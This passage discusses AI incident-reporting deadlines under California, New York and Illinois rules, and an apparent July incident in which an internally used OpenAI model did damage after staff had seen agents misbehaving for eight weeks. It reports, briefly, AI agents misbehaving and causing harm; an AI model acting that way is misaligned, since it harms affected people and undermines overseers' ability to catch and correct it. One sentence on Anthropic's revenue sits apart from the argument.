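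Some governments now require developers to report serious incidents. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Constantin notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the damage in July, because OpenAI used it only internally.

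These deadlines are far shorter than the two-year lag in scientific advice off Newfoundland before 1977. But OpenAI disclosed its role two days after the alert of 19 July, sooner than either state law would require. The harmful delay came in the eight weeks before that, when staff had seen agents misbehaving but had not yet recognised anything they needed to report.
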